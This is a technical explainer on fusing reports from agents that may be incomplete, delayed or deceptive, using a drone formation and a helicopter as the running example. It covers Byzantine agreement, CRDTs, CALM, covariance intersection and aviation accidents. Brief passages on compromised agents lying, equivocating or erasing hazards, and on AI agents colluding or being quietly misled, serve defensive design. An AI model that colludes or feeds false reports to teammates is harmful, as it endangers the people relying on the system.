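# Fusing shared context from incomplete, delayed or deceptive reports, and acting safely without consensus

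## Shared context, agreement and safety

Shared context is the description of a situation that several agents build from one another's reports and act on. An agent is any participant that observes, sends messages and acts, such as a vehicle, a sensor node or a computer program. No agent observes everything, so each depends on messages from the others, which may be incomplete, late or false. Work on the problem comes from distributed computing, estimation and control, and the engineering of aircraft and road vehicles.

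Zager, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Uncertainties in Decentralized Context Models of Autonomous Robot Teams*, describe a typical case from robotics. Their drones and ground robots keep a "context model", a record of nearby objects with position, type and confidence. Each robot builds its own copy from what it observes and what its neighbours send, without a central computer. They list problems including sensor noise, blocked views, delayed and lost packets, robots that drop out, and perception software from different vendors that classifies the same object differently. They assume that every robot is trustworthy and that odd behaviour comes only from hardware faults, so their analysis does not cover robots that lie.

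Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that interact through messages or a shared environment and may hold private information. He argues that securing each agent separately does not secure the group, because agents can collude through actions that each look harmless.

### Seven drones and a helicopter

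Seven drones fly in close formation at 20 m/s towards a helicopter crossing their path. They can pass under it together, or they can stop and hover.

The drones may pass only if the evidence rules out every helicopter altitude below 115 m. They must also all choose to pass, since a drone that carries on while its neighbour brakes may hit that neighbour. Each drone can hover without the others' agreement because it can stop in its reserved slot, a volume of air that the other drones keep out of.

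Up to two of the seven agents may be compromised, and nobody knows which. In the usual notation, there are n = 7 agents, and the design must tolerate up to f = 2 faulty ones. The other five are honest, and each measures the helicopter's altitude to within 4 m. The true altitude is 121 m.

| Honest report | Altitudes it leaves possible | Enough by itself to permit passing? |
|---|---|---|
| 118 m | 114 to 122 m | No |
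| 120 m | 116 to 124 m | Yes |
| 121 m | 117 to 125 m | Yes |
| 122 m | 118 to 126 m | Yes |
| 124 m | 120 to 128 m | Yes |

If every drone acted on its own reading, four honest drones would pass and one would stop, even with no lies or faulty sensors, so the drones have to communicate. A message takes at most 100 ms over a good radio link, during which the formation flies 2 m, but there is no limit on the delay when the link is bad.

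### Truth, agreement and safe action

Fusion combines several reports into one estimate with a stated uncertainty. It addresses whether the altitude the formation's drones use is correct. Agreement protocols address whether all the honest drones have the same value for that altitude. Neither settles whether the resulting movements are safe, as two short cases show.

- All seven drones hold 121 m, but the helicopter has sunk to 110 m since the last report. They agree completely, and passing underneath would break the 115 m rule.
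- One drone puts the helicopter at 118 m, its neighbour puts it at 124 m, and they never resolve the difference. Each stops in its own slot, and nobody is in danger.

Matching but false sensor readings have caused an airliner to dive. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, covers an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. During the climb, sensors 1 and 2 froze at nearly the same value, about 4.5°. The flight control computers compared each sensor with the average of all three, and used only sensors 1 and 2 as long as both passed that check. As the aircraft gained speed, the highest angle the computers allowed fell to 4.2°, below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the stall protection pushed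 the nose down, and the descent reached about 4,000 feet per minute before the crew stopped it. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third sensor because it differed from the other two. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* notes that the rejected sensor was the one working correctly.

Two sensors had failed in the same way at the same time, with no deception involved, and the check accepted readings as correct if they were close to each other. The crew regained normal handling after technicians on the ground looked at the three values, suspected that the matching pair had frozen, and suggested switching off one or both of the units supplying those two values.

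The midair collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, involved failures of shared context, agreement and safety. According to Military Times' *FAA, Army failures contributed to fatal DC air collision, report finds* (2026), investigators found that a known altimeter problem had probably led the Army helicopter's crew to believe they were 100 feet lower than they were. The crew also told the controller that they had the approaching jet in sight. A simulation at the investigators' hearing suggested that they were probably looking at a different aircraft, though WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC, investigators conclude* (2026) treats this as unsettled. If the simulation is right, the controller and crew seemed to agree but were talking about different jets. The crew also missed part of the instruction to pass behind the jet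 because a transmission was blocked. Few safeguards remained once the shared picture was wrong. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* adds that the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system, and that altitude limits prevented the jet's collision-avoidance system from issuing its higher-level warning.

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, also defend safe action without a common picture. They argue that coherent team behaviour comes from compatible local decisions, coordinated through task assignments, timing expectations and rules for keeping apart, rather than from reconstructing one global state. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, but the hover slots are a simple example of this approach. They also warn that opponents can make small, plausible distortions at the moment of a replan or a handover, which can leave a team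 wrong about its own state while every component works normally.

### What agreement requires

Zager and colleagues use the word "consensus" for beliefs that converge towards a consistent interpretation. Distributed computing uses it for something stricter, also called exact agreement. In the version that Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, set out, each agent starts with a value and at some point irreversibly decides on one. Three conditions apply:

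- Agreement: no two correct agents decide on different values.
- Validity: the decision has a stated connection to the starting values. In their version, if all agents start with the same value, that value must be the decision.
- Termination: every correct agent eventually decides.

Validity is the only one of these conditions that connects the decision to the world. The version just given doesn't constrain the decision about the helicopter's altitude, because the five honest readings all differ. A protocol that made every drone decide on 300 m would satisfy it. A stricter condition requires the decision to lie within the range of the honest inputs, here 118 to 124 m. Every honest reading is within 4 m of the truth, so any value between two of them is too, and a decision of 119 m or more would guarantee the required 115 m. The guarantee depends on the sensors as much as on the protocol. If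 the honest drones shared an undetected error of 10 m, the agreed value could be wrong by the same amount.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) separates agreeing on a plan from avoiding a bad one. The loyal generals camped around an enemy city must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues called the second condition hard to formalize and did not try to define a bad plan. They reasoned instead that under a majority vote, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad.

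That reasoning fails for the drones. Suppose that on another day three honest drones cannot rule out an altitude below 115 m and vote to hover, while two honest drones vote to pass. If two compromised drones also vote to pass, the formation passes by four votes to three. Hovering would have been harmless but passing may not be, so a close vote among honest drones does not make the two options equally acceptable. The condition for deciding "pass" must therefore include the 115 m rule.

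Consensus also doesn't determine when each agent decides. *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange (Extended Abstract)* (2025) contrasts *eventual* Byzantine agreement, in which correct agents can decide at different times, with *simultaneous* agreement, in which they must all decide at the same time. To pass under the helicopter together, the drones need something close to simultaneous agreement, or a decision that includes a start time and reaches every drone before that time.

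Some tasks need only approximate agreement, in which honest agents' final values must lie within a chosen distance of one another and inside the range of the honest inputs. This suits choosing an altitude better than choosing between passing and hovering, because there is no halfway value between those two.

### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made precise the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which is used throughout this work. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run of the system violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. No matter how a run has gone so far, it can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a system's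 runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Termination requires only that a decision is eventually made, so a decision that arrives after the formation has reached the helicopter still satisfies it. A requirement to decide within two seconds is a safety property, because once two seconds pass without a decision, no later event can undo the violation. Designers who need an answer in time need the requirement with a deadline, which is harder to guarantee.

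The word "safety" can also mislead newcomers. A protocol is safe in the technical sense if no two honest drones ever decide differently, even if the drones fly into a rotor. Physical safety becomes a property of the system only if the designer specifies it, for instance as "no drone is ever underneath the helicopter while the helicopter is below 115 m".

### How agents fail

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four kinds of fault, in increasing order of severity.

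| Fault | Behaviour of the faulty agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash (fail-stop) | Works correctly, then stops for good | A drone's computer dies and it sends nothing more |
| Omission | Follows the protocol, but some messages to or from it vanish | A damaged antenna loses every third packet |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Does anything, but cannot forge another agent's signature | A drone reports 90 m but cannot invent a neighbour's report |
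| Byzantine, without signatures | Does anything, though receivers know who sent each message | A drone reports 90 m and claims that its neighbour did too |

A Byzantine agent need not be malicious. A drone that reports 90 m because its altimeter has frozen counts towards f just as a hijacked drone does, and the A321 case shows that two such faults can occur together.

The characteristic Byzantine behaviour is equivocation, or telling different agents different things about the same matter. A compromised drone might send 130 m to three of its neighbours and 100 m to the other three. If each drone put the value it received into the same formula, honest drones could correctly calculate different answers. Lamport and colleagues therefore imposed two requirements on every report. All honest agents must use the same value for a given sender, whether or not that sender is honest, and if the sender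 is honest, it must be the value sent. Meeting both requires extra rounds of messages and enough honest agents. Without signatures, the smallest group that can withstand two Byzantine members is seven.

### How late a message can be

Timing assumptions matter as much as fault assumptions. A *synchronous* system has known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one agent can run than another. An *asynchronous* system has no such limits, so an agent cannot tell whether a silent neighbour has crashed or is merely slow, however long it waits.

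Dwork and colleagues introduced *partial synchrony* for the cases in between. In one version, a limit exists but nobody knows it in advance. In the other, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. The drones fit the second version because their 100 ms limit holds once the link is good, and nobody can say when that will be. After that moment, the limit only has to hold long enough for the protocol to finish.

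Dwork and colleagues rejected the approach of declaring an agent faulty whenever its message exceeds a fixed time limit, which for the drones might be 100 ms. If the limit is too short, all the agents may soon count as faulty, and consensus guarantees nothing about what faulty agents decide. A burst of interference could put all five honest drones in the formation in that position at once. Dwork and colleagues instead preserved agreement and validity however badly the network behaves, and guaranteed termination only if the delays eventually come under the limit. The citation for the paper's 2007 Dijkstra Prize credits it with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems. Under this approach, a bad link may leave the drones flying at 20 m/s without a decision, and the protocol does not specify what they should do in the meantime.

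### The order of decisions

A designer can take the choices in the following order, since each one narrows those after it.

1. List the actions and mark those that need a common choice. Passing does, and hovering in a reserved slot does not.
2. State what must be true before each action is permissible, with its margin: 115 m, given sensors that err by up to 4 m.
3. Choose how to combine honest readings so that the stated uncertainty is never smaller than the real one.
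4. Decide how quickly a report loses its value. The helicopter moves, and so does the formation.
5. Fix f and the kind of fault, count failures with a common cause, and limit what that many false reports can do to the estimate.
6. Decide whether some sources deserve more trust than others, and on what evidence.
7. Check whether exact agreement is possible with the available n, f and timing. If it is not, or if the action does not require it, settle for approximate or partial agreement.
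8. Set the latest moment at which a decision is still useful, and name the fallback action, one that an agent can take alone, for when that moment passes.
9. Make sure that the fallback stays available throughout. A drone that has flown too close to the helicopter to stop no longer has hovering as an option.
10. Test the whole system with late messages, lost messages and liars together.

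## Deciding which actions need agreement

A designer starts by writing the safety condition as an invariant, a statement about the joint state of all the agents that must always be true. The formation's invariant combines the 115 m rule with the requirement that no two drones occupy the same space. It has to cover the whole formation because agents whose views differ slightly can take actions that are reasonable individually but unsafe together. Imani and Lan point out that this is a particular risk near the boundary between two choices.

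The designer then checks each pair of actions to see whether the invariant would still hold if two agents took them with different information and without exchanging messages.

Two drones can both hover safely because each has its own slot. They can also both pass safely if they start together and the helicopter is high enough. If one passes while the other hovers, they may collide, so at least one of the two actions needs prior agreement, and the designer can choose which. Requiring agreement only for passing lets the drones still hover when the radio link is bad.

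### Invariant confluence

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, turned this question into an exact test for databases with copies on several servers. Each server changes its own copy, and the servers later combine copies with a merge rule, which in the simplest case takes the union of two sets of records. A set of operations is *invariant confluent* if any two valid states that servers reach separately from a common starting point merge into a valid state. In symbols, I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) must be true for every such pair of states D₁ and D₂, where I is the invariant and ⊔ is the merge.

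Bailis and colleagues proved that servers can keep the invariant, keep responding and eventually converge without coordination if and only if the operations pass this test. Each server then only has to check its own changes. If the operations fail the test, some pair of valid states merges into an invalid one. If the link between two servers breaks while each is moving toward one of those states, neither can detect whether the other has made the conflicting change, so each must either wait or risk an invalid result later.

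Adding sightings to a shared set passes the test. Suppose the invariant is that every sighting carries a time and its sender's signature. Drones A and B both hold {s₁} when the link fails. A adds s₂, B adds s₃, and their sets later merge into {s₁, s₂, s₃}. Every sighting in the merged set came from A's set or B's set, so the merged set satisfies the invariant if both of theirs did.

Claiming a landing pad needs agreement, because separate claims can break the invariant that each pad has at most one owner. Suppose that while the link is down, A records "pad 5: A" and B records "pad 5: B". Each record is valid alone, but combining them gives pad 5 two owners. Bailis and colleagues' paper has a corresponding example, a payroll database in which two servers give Stan and Mary the same employee number, 5.

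The drones can avoid this problem by requesting any pad instead of pad 5 in particular, if each drone received its own group of pads before take-off. Each can then choose a pad from its group without consulting the others. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) states the general rule that a choice with a single owner needs no coordination. The hover slots work in the same way. The drones must agree on how to allocate them, but they can do so on the ground, where delay does no harm. Two drones that want to swap slots in flight need to agree again, because the swap has two owners.

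The designer has to test each pair of actions from every state the system can reach. Suppose at least one drone must keep the helicopter in camera view. Any two drones can safely turn away if three are watching, but if only two are watching, each may turn away believing the other is still looking. Bailis and colleagues found that a single pair of operations was enough to expose every failing case they examined, though they acknowledged that more unusual systems might need longer sequences.

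Avoiding unnecessary agreement can save a lot of time. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon that had to agree on every change to the same data could make only about 12 changes a second. In TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier's database, they found that 10 of the 12 consistency rules passed the test. The other two required consecutive order numbers. Their prototype assigned each order number at the last moment on a single server and did everything else without coordination. It processed 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best. Similarly, the drones can exchange sightings and prepare both manoeuvres without coordinating, and coordinate only on the decision to pass.

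The test protects only the invariants that the designer has written down. If the designer leaves out the rule that two drones must not occupy the same space, analyzing the 115 m rule alone will not reveal that a passing drone could hit a hovering one.

### Conclusions that later reports cannot overturn

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") provides a similar test for conclusions. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if more input can only add to its output, so that P(S) ⊆ P(T) whenever S ⊆ T. According to the theorem, monotonic programs are exactly the ones that several machines can run without coordinating and still get consistent results. "Consistent" here means that the outcome does not depend on the order in which messages arrive.

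Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the theorem with two similar tasks. Deadlock detection looks for a ring of programs all waiting for one another. A machine that finds a ring can announce it immediately, because no further information can break it. Garbage collection looks for stored objects that nothing refers to. A machine that has not yet reported may hold a reference to an object that seems unused, so every machine must confirm that it has nothing to add before any machine declares the object garbage.

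"A hazard was reported" is like the deadlock, because one report establishes it and later reports cannot make it untrue. "No hazard exists" is like the garbage. Before a drone can conclude it, the drone must know who belongs to the formation and hear from every member, so a single silent drone can delay the conclusion indefinitely. Even a drone that already has all the sightings must still ask whether there are more.

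The wording of a condition can determine whether it is monotone. "The helicopter was at 115 m or higher at 12:00:01" can be monotone. If at most two drones are compromised, any three drones whose reports rule out lower altitudes at that moment include at least one honest drone, and later messages cannot reduce the number of such reports. "The helicopter is at 115 m or higher now" is not monotone, because it may become false as the helicopter moves. Even the monotone version is not enough to decide whether to pass, because one drone may have received the three reports while its neighbour has not.

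The original theorem covered queries with one correct answer. Hellerstein extends it to tasks with several acceptable outcomes, such as electing a leader. Coordination becomes necessary when an output requires what he calls a *commitment*, an irrevocable decision that rules out a possibility which no remaining alternative includes. He identifies three recurring patterns, each of which could arise in the formation:

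- putting simultaneous events in order, such as deciding which drone goes under first
- choosing among competing values, such as "pass" and "hover"
- excluding input before it arrives, such as declaring the list of hazards complete.

One well-placed agreement can remove the need for others. Hellerstein's example is a database whose copies all execute the same agreed list of commands. Once they agree on the list, the copies need no further locking internally. Similarly, if the drones agree on "pass at 12:00:10, in the order 1 to 7", each can calculate its own path without another message.

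### Merging copies automatically

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose copies can always be merged automatically. The result doesn't depend on the order in which copies arrive, how an agent groups them, or whether one arrives twice. In *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, Li and Lee (2025) prove necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of convergence.

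The two-phase set is a simple CRDT. It keeps two sets that only grow, one of items that anyone has added and one of items that anyone has removed. The merge rule takes the union of the added sets and the union of the removed sets. The visible list is everything added but not removed. Two drones might merge their hazard lists as follows.

| Copy | Added | Removed | Visible hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
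| Drone 1 | mast, crane | none | mast, crane |
| Drone 2 | mast, balloon | mast | balloon |
| Both, after merging | mast, crane, balloon | mast | crane, balloon |

The stored sets are monotone, but the visible list is not, since Drone 1 showed the mast as a hazard until the merge and then withdrew it. Hellerstein uses this data type to show that a client can act on an answer that a later merge contradicts. A removed item stays removed, so if the mast goes up again, the drones have to record it under a new name.

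### The price of consistency during a network split

Eric Brewer conjectured that no system can have consistency, availability and tolerance of partitions (splits in the network that stop messages crossing) all at once. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved this, now known as the CAP theorem, for a single shared record. The drones cannot prevent radio failures, so they have to choose between consistency and availability while a split lasts.

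Suppose each drone keeps a copy of a shared record, currently set to "hover", and a network split cuts off drones 1 to 4 from drones 5 to 7. Drone 1 changes the record to "pass", and the change completes on its side of the split. Drone 6 then reads the record. Strict consistency, in which the copies behave like a single record, requires the answer "pass", but drone 6 cannot have received any message about the change. Drone 6 can either wait for the split to end, which sacrifices availability, or answer "hover", which sacrifices consistency.

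The theorem applies only to some tasks. Hellerstein and Alvaro observe that monotone programs can have all three properties, and Hellerstein shows that a task avoids the trade-off exactly when separated agents' answers can always be extended to a common permitted answer. During the split, all seven drones can keep recording sightings, and any of them can hover. They can't jointly decide to pass, but this is acceptable as long as they can all still stop.

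### Converging on something false

Drones can converge on a shared record that is false. If a compromised drone adds "mast" to the removed set, every honest drone will merge that entry, as the merge rule requires, and they will all stop showing a mast that is still standing.

*Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) gives an algorithm that lets honest nodes converge and keep their invariants however many other nodes are Byzantine, if the operations are invariant confluent. This guarantee is stronger than tolerating two liars among seven, but it covers only what the invariants express. A signature shows who sent a sighting, but the sighting may still be false.

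The drones could limit the damage with a better invariant, accepting a removal only if it carries the signature of the drone that reported the hazard. A compromised drone could then erase only its own reports. It could still invent hazards, which might make the formation hover unnecessarily. Hiding a real hazard is more dangerous, so removals should have stricter rules than additions.

Experiments with language-model agents have run into related problems. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents wrote parts of a web application in one shared document. They exchanged no direct messages and coordinated by watching one another's edits. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence, for a total of 600 runs.

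| Measure | Parallel agents compared with sequential work |
|---|---|
| Time, best task (tic-tac-toe) | 21.1% shorter |
| Time, worst task (algorithm visualizer) | 39.4% longer |
| Time, all tasks pooled | 13.1% longer |
| Score for the speed and efficiency of the code | 25% higher |
| Score for code quality | 7.7% lower |
| Score for accessibility | 5.6% lower |

The parallel agents wrote far more code on the three tasks where they were slower, including 189% more on the visualizer, so coordination does not account for all of the extra time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the scores, and no human checked them.

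Every copy of the document converged, but the merged code could still contain duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev estimated the rate of such conflicts at 5–10% after inspecting 60 runs. He also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. If these measure the same thing, the overall rate should be at least 20%, so the true rate is unclear.

The way agents claim work has the same weakness as the landing pads. An agent writes its name beside a task, waits 50 ms, and starts if its name is still there. The median update took 50 ms to spread, but 5% took more than 200 ms. Two agents could claim the same task, each still see its own name after 50 ms, and both begin. Pugachev's proof that only one agent wins applies only if the copies have converged by the time the agents check. A double claim in a document wastes some work, but two drones with the same claim could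 collide.

Another approach is to record disagreements instead of merging conflicting claims. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared memory for language-model agents that marks each claim as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Simple rules catch mechanical clashes, and a language model judges the remaining contradictions. On 75 questions with conflicting evidence and anonymized sources, the system answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single agent and 61% for a majority vote. The system addresses which claim to believe. The paper also includes a procedure for when several reasonable plans compete for one resource, such as a landing pad, but does not validate it.

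### Sorting the drones' decisions

This table sorts the formation's decisions by the kind of agreement they need, assuming the drones received their slots and groups of landing pads before take-off.

| Decision | Agreement needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a signed sighting to the shared set | None | Valid sets always merge into a valid set |
| Raise a hazard alarm | None | Later reports cannot undo the fact that a drone reported a hazard |
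| Hover in its own slot, before any decision to pass | None | The slot has one owner and the other drones keep out |
| Land on a pad from its own group | None | No other drone may choose that pad |
| Estimate the helicopter's altitude | Approximate | Drones can hold slightly different values if each allows for the error |
| Match speed and spacing | Approximate | The gaps between drones can absorb small differences |
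| Declare the hazard list complete | Exact | A missing report could reverse the conclusion, so all must close the same list |
| Pass under the helicopter, with a start time and order | Exact | A drone that passes while its neighbour hovers may hit it |
| Swap slots or claim an unassigned pad | Exact | Separate choices could put two drones in one place |

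## Combining honest but incomplete observations

The drones only need to agree approximately on the helicopter's altitude, but each one still has to combine several readings into one estimate and reliably judge how uncertain that estimate is. The standard methods assume that every agent reports honestly and on time.

They usually measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared error. An altimeter with a variance of 4 m² has a typical error, or standard deviation, of 2 m, so the drones' 4 m limit is two standard deviations. For several quantities, such as position along two axes, a covariance matrix P holds the variance of each quantity and shows how their errors vary together.

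### Adding independent information

The inverse of the covariance, P⁻¹, measures how much information an estimate carries. If the errors in n estimates x₁ to xₙ are independent, their information adds up, and each estimate has a weight in proportion to its information:

P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ + … + Pₙ⁻¹

x = P (P₁⁻¹x₁ + P₂⁻¹x₂ + … + Pₙ⁻¹xₙ)

Each of the five honest altitude readings has information of 1/4. Their combined information is 5/4, which gives an estimate of 121 m with a variance of 0.8. The range within two standard deviations of the estimate is 119.2 to 122.8 m, so even the drone that measured 118 m now has enough evidence to pass. If one altimeter had a variance of 1 instead of 4, its reading would count four times as much as each of the others.

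*Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion* (Noack, Sijs and colleagues) derives this rule from the Kalman filter, the standard method of tracking a moving object by alternately predicting its state and correcting the prediction with measurements. In this "information form", each node can add its contribution to the total it receives and forward only the new total. This reduces radio traffic, but the receiver can't tell which readings went into the total.

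### Counting the same data twice

Noack and colleagues give an example with four nodes. A sends its reading to B and C, which each fuse it with their own reading and forward the result to D. D therefore receives A's reading twice, with nothing to show that the two results share it. If every reading has a variance of 4, B and C each reach a variance of 2, and the independence rule gives D a variance of 1. But D's estimate is half A's reading plus a quarter each of B's and C's, so its true variance is 1.5.

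The error is much worse when data travel in a loop. If two drones hold the same reading, with a variance of 4, and keep fusing each other's estimates, they will calculate a variance of 2, then 1, and about 0.004 after ten exchanges, even though neither has received any new information.

A single exchange is enough to mislead the formation. The drone that measured 118 m has a range of 114 to 122 m, so it may not pass under the 115 m rule. If it fuses its estimate with a neighbour's copy of the same reading, the range appears to shrink to 115.2 to 120.8 m, which satisfies the rule.

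Errors can also be correlated even when the drones have exchanged nothing. If two drones predict the helicopter's path with the same motion model and the helicopter climbs unexpectedly, both predictions err in the same direction. Two drones that start from the same estimate also share its error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions reused maps as another source of unknown correlation.

### Keeping track of shared data

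The most direct remedy is to send labelled readings instead of fused estimates. A receiver that gets the same reading twice keeps one copy, as the drones do with their shared set of sightings, and applies the independence rule once. This takes little traffic for seven altitudes, but relaying every reading in a large network takes a lot, and the nodes nearest the centre carry most of it.

A channel filter works with fused estimates. The agents at either end of a link keep a record of the information that they already have in common through that link, and subtract it when they fuse:

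P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹ − P_C⁻¹

Here P_C is the covariance of the common estimate. For two drones that hold the same reading, the fused inverse variance is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/4, so the variance stays at 4 however often they repeat the exchange.

According to *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021), this method can give every agent the same estimate as a central computer with all the data. It requires a network without loops, messages sent at every time step without delay, and linear models with independent Gaussian noise. Loops are a problem because data can bypass a link's record. In a triangle of drones, the first drone's reading can reach the third through the second, and the record on the direct link between the first and third will not include it. The formation could avoid loops by communicating along a chain, but a single broken link would then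 split the network in two.

A method that relies on more information about the other sensors can fail badly if one of its assumptions is slightly wrong. In *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations*, Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck simulated 100 sensors tracking one object with an algorithm that requires every sensor to have the accuracy figures of all the others. With all sensors working, it matched the best central estimate. They then gave each sensor a 20% chance of failure and configured the algorithm for 20 failures. Only 15 sensors failed, and this mismatch biased the result. The average errors on the two axes were 3.833 and 2.687, compared with 0.123 and 0.138 for the best central estimate. The paper proposes a correction that removes this bias.

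### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, requires no record of what the agents have shared. It averages the information in two estimates instead of adding it, using a weight ω between 0 and 1:

P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P (ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B)

Designers usually choose the ω that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. If both inputs are conservative, meaning that their stated uncertainty is never smaller than the real one, the output is conservative too, for any correlation between them and any value of ω. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, therefore describe such a rule as *preserving* conservativeness. The rule can't correct an input whose stated variance was already too small.

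Suppose drone A measures the helicopter's east–west position well and its north–south position poorly, with covariance P_A = diag(1, 9). Drone B views the helicopter from another side and has covariance P_B = diag(9, 1). With ω = 0.5, the information on each axis is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9, so the variance is 1.8. The independence rule adds the information to get 10/9, for a variance of 0.9. Both rules give the same position here and differ only in its uncertainty.

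The real variance can reach the larger figure. Suppose A's east–west error always equals B's north–south error, and A's north–south error always equals B's east–west error. The variance of the fused position along the south-west to north-east diagonal is then 1.8, twice what the independence rule gives.

Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that when nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates, no linear rule guarantees a tighter error bound than covariance intersection. Any linear method that gives a smaller bound must therefore understate the error in some cases. Trumpf and colleagues extended the result to partial estimates, such as when one drone estimates the helicopter's altitude and distance and another estimates its distance and bearing.

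The proof does not extend to three or more estimates. In a counterexample by Reinhardt and colleagues, covariance intersection bounds the error of three estimates with a circle of radius about 0.69, but a circle of radius about 0.58 would enclose every result that optimal fusion with known correlations could produce. A better method may therefore exist, but Reinhardt and colleagues did not give a rule that achieves the smaller circle.

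The guarantee reduces precision when the data are independent. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that covariance intersection treats all the data as totally correlated and cannot exploit independent information. For a single quantity such as altitude, it never gives a variance below that of the best input. Combining the five honest readings would leave the variance at 4 instead of reducing it to 0.8. If the readings had averaged 118 m, the independence rule would put the lower limit at 116.2 m and the formation could pass, while covariance intersection would put it at 114 m and the formation would have to hover.

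Split covariance intersection recovers some of this precision when the designer knows that part of each error is independent. Suppose each drone's altimeter has an error variance of 4, with 3 from its own noise and 1 from a pressure correction that all the drones share. With ω = 0.5, the method doubles only the shared part, giving each of two readings a variance of 3 + 2 = 5. It then fuses them as independent estimates, for a variance of 2.5. Ordinary covariance intersection would give 4, and assuming full independence would give 2, which is too low.

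When sensors have hard error limits, each agent can keep a set that must contain the true value and shrink it using its neighbours' information. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods of this kind. For the five honest drones, the altitude ranges overlap only between 120 and 122 m. Receiving the same range twice does not change the overlap, so double counting does no harm. However, one faulty sensor can move the overlap away from the true value or leave no overlap.

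### Averaging with neighbours

In a consensus filter, agents reach a common estimate by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. At each round, agent i moves its value zᵢ towards the values zⱼ it receives:

new zᵢ = zᵢ + ε Σⱼ (zⱼ − zᵢ)

The step size ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.25, two neighbours holding 118 and 124 m would move to 119.5 and 122.5 m. If every link works in both directions and the network is connected, a suitable step size brings all the values to the average of the starting values.

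The speed of agreement depends on the network's layout. The network's Laplacian matrix has each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each link. Doostmohammadian and colleagues explain that the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ₂, governs convergence. A larger λ₂ means faster agreement, and λ₂ is zero if the network is in separate pieces. The following figures use the best constant step size for each layout and allow 100 ms per round.

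| Links between the seven drones | λ₂ | Rounds to cut disagreement to 1% | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.20 | 45 | 90 m |
| Ring | 0.75 | 12 | 24 m |
| Every drone to every other | 7 | 1 | 2 m |

Joining the two ends of the chain adds only one link but cuts the time by almost three-quarters.

Doostmohammadian and colleagues distinguish filters that run one round of communication between measurements from those that run many. A single round uses fewer messages but may require the agents to observe more of the system. More rounds usually improve accuracy.

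Consensus Kalman filters also average the agents' information to calculate a covariance, but Noack and colleagues warn that this covariance generally neither matches nor bounds the actual error. The drones would need a separate bound on the error before using the estimate to decide whether to pass. Plain averaging also doesn't protect against a drone that sends 130 m every round, because the others will gradually move to that value.

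### Seeing nothing and being unable to see

A drone that reports no crane ahead may have searched the area and found nothing, or it may have been in cloud. Suppose its camera detects a crane nine times in ten when one is in view and never raises a false alarm. If the probability of a crane was 50% beforehand, detecting none with a clear view lowers it to about 9%, while detecting none in cloud leaves it at 50%.

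A drone may list zero hazards because there are none or because it missed them, so each drone should also send the area it searched and how well it could see. Before the drones declare the hazard list complete, they must check that these areas cover the whole route.

Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes ignorance from doubt. An agent divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. Mass on the set {crane, clear} means the evidence does not favour either.

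| Drone's observation | {crane} | {clear} | {crane, clear} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hides the area | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A blurred image supports both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good view, no crane found | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The *belief* that there is a crane is the mass on {crane}. The *plausibility* is that mass plus the mass on {crane, clear}. The drone in cloud has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, while the drone with the blurred image has 0.5 for both, although a single probability of 50% could describe either drone.

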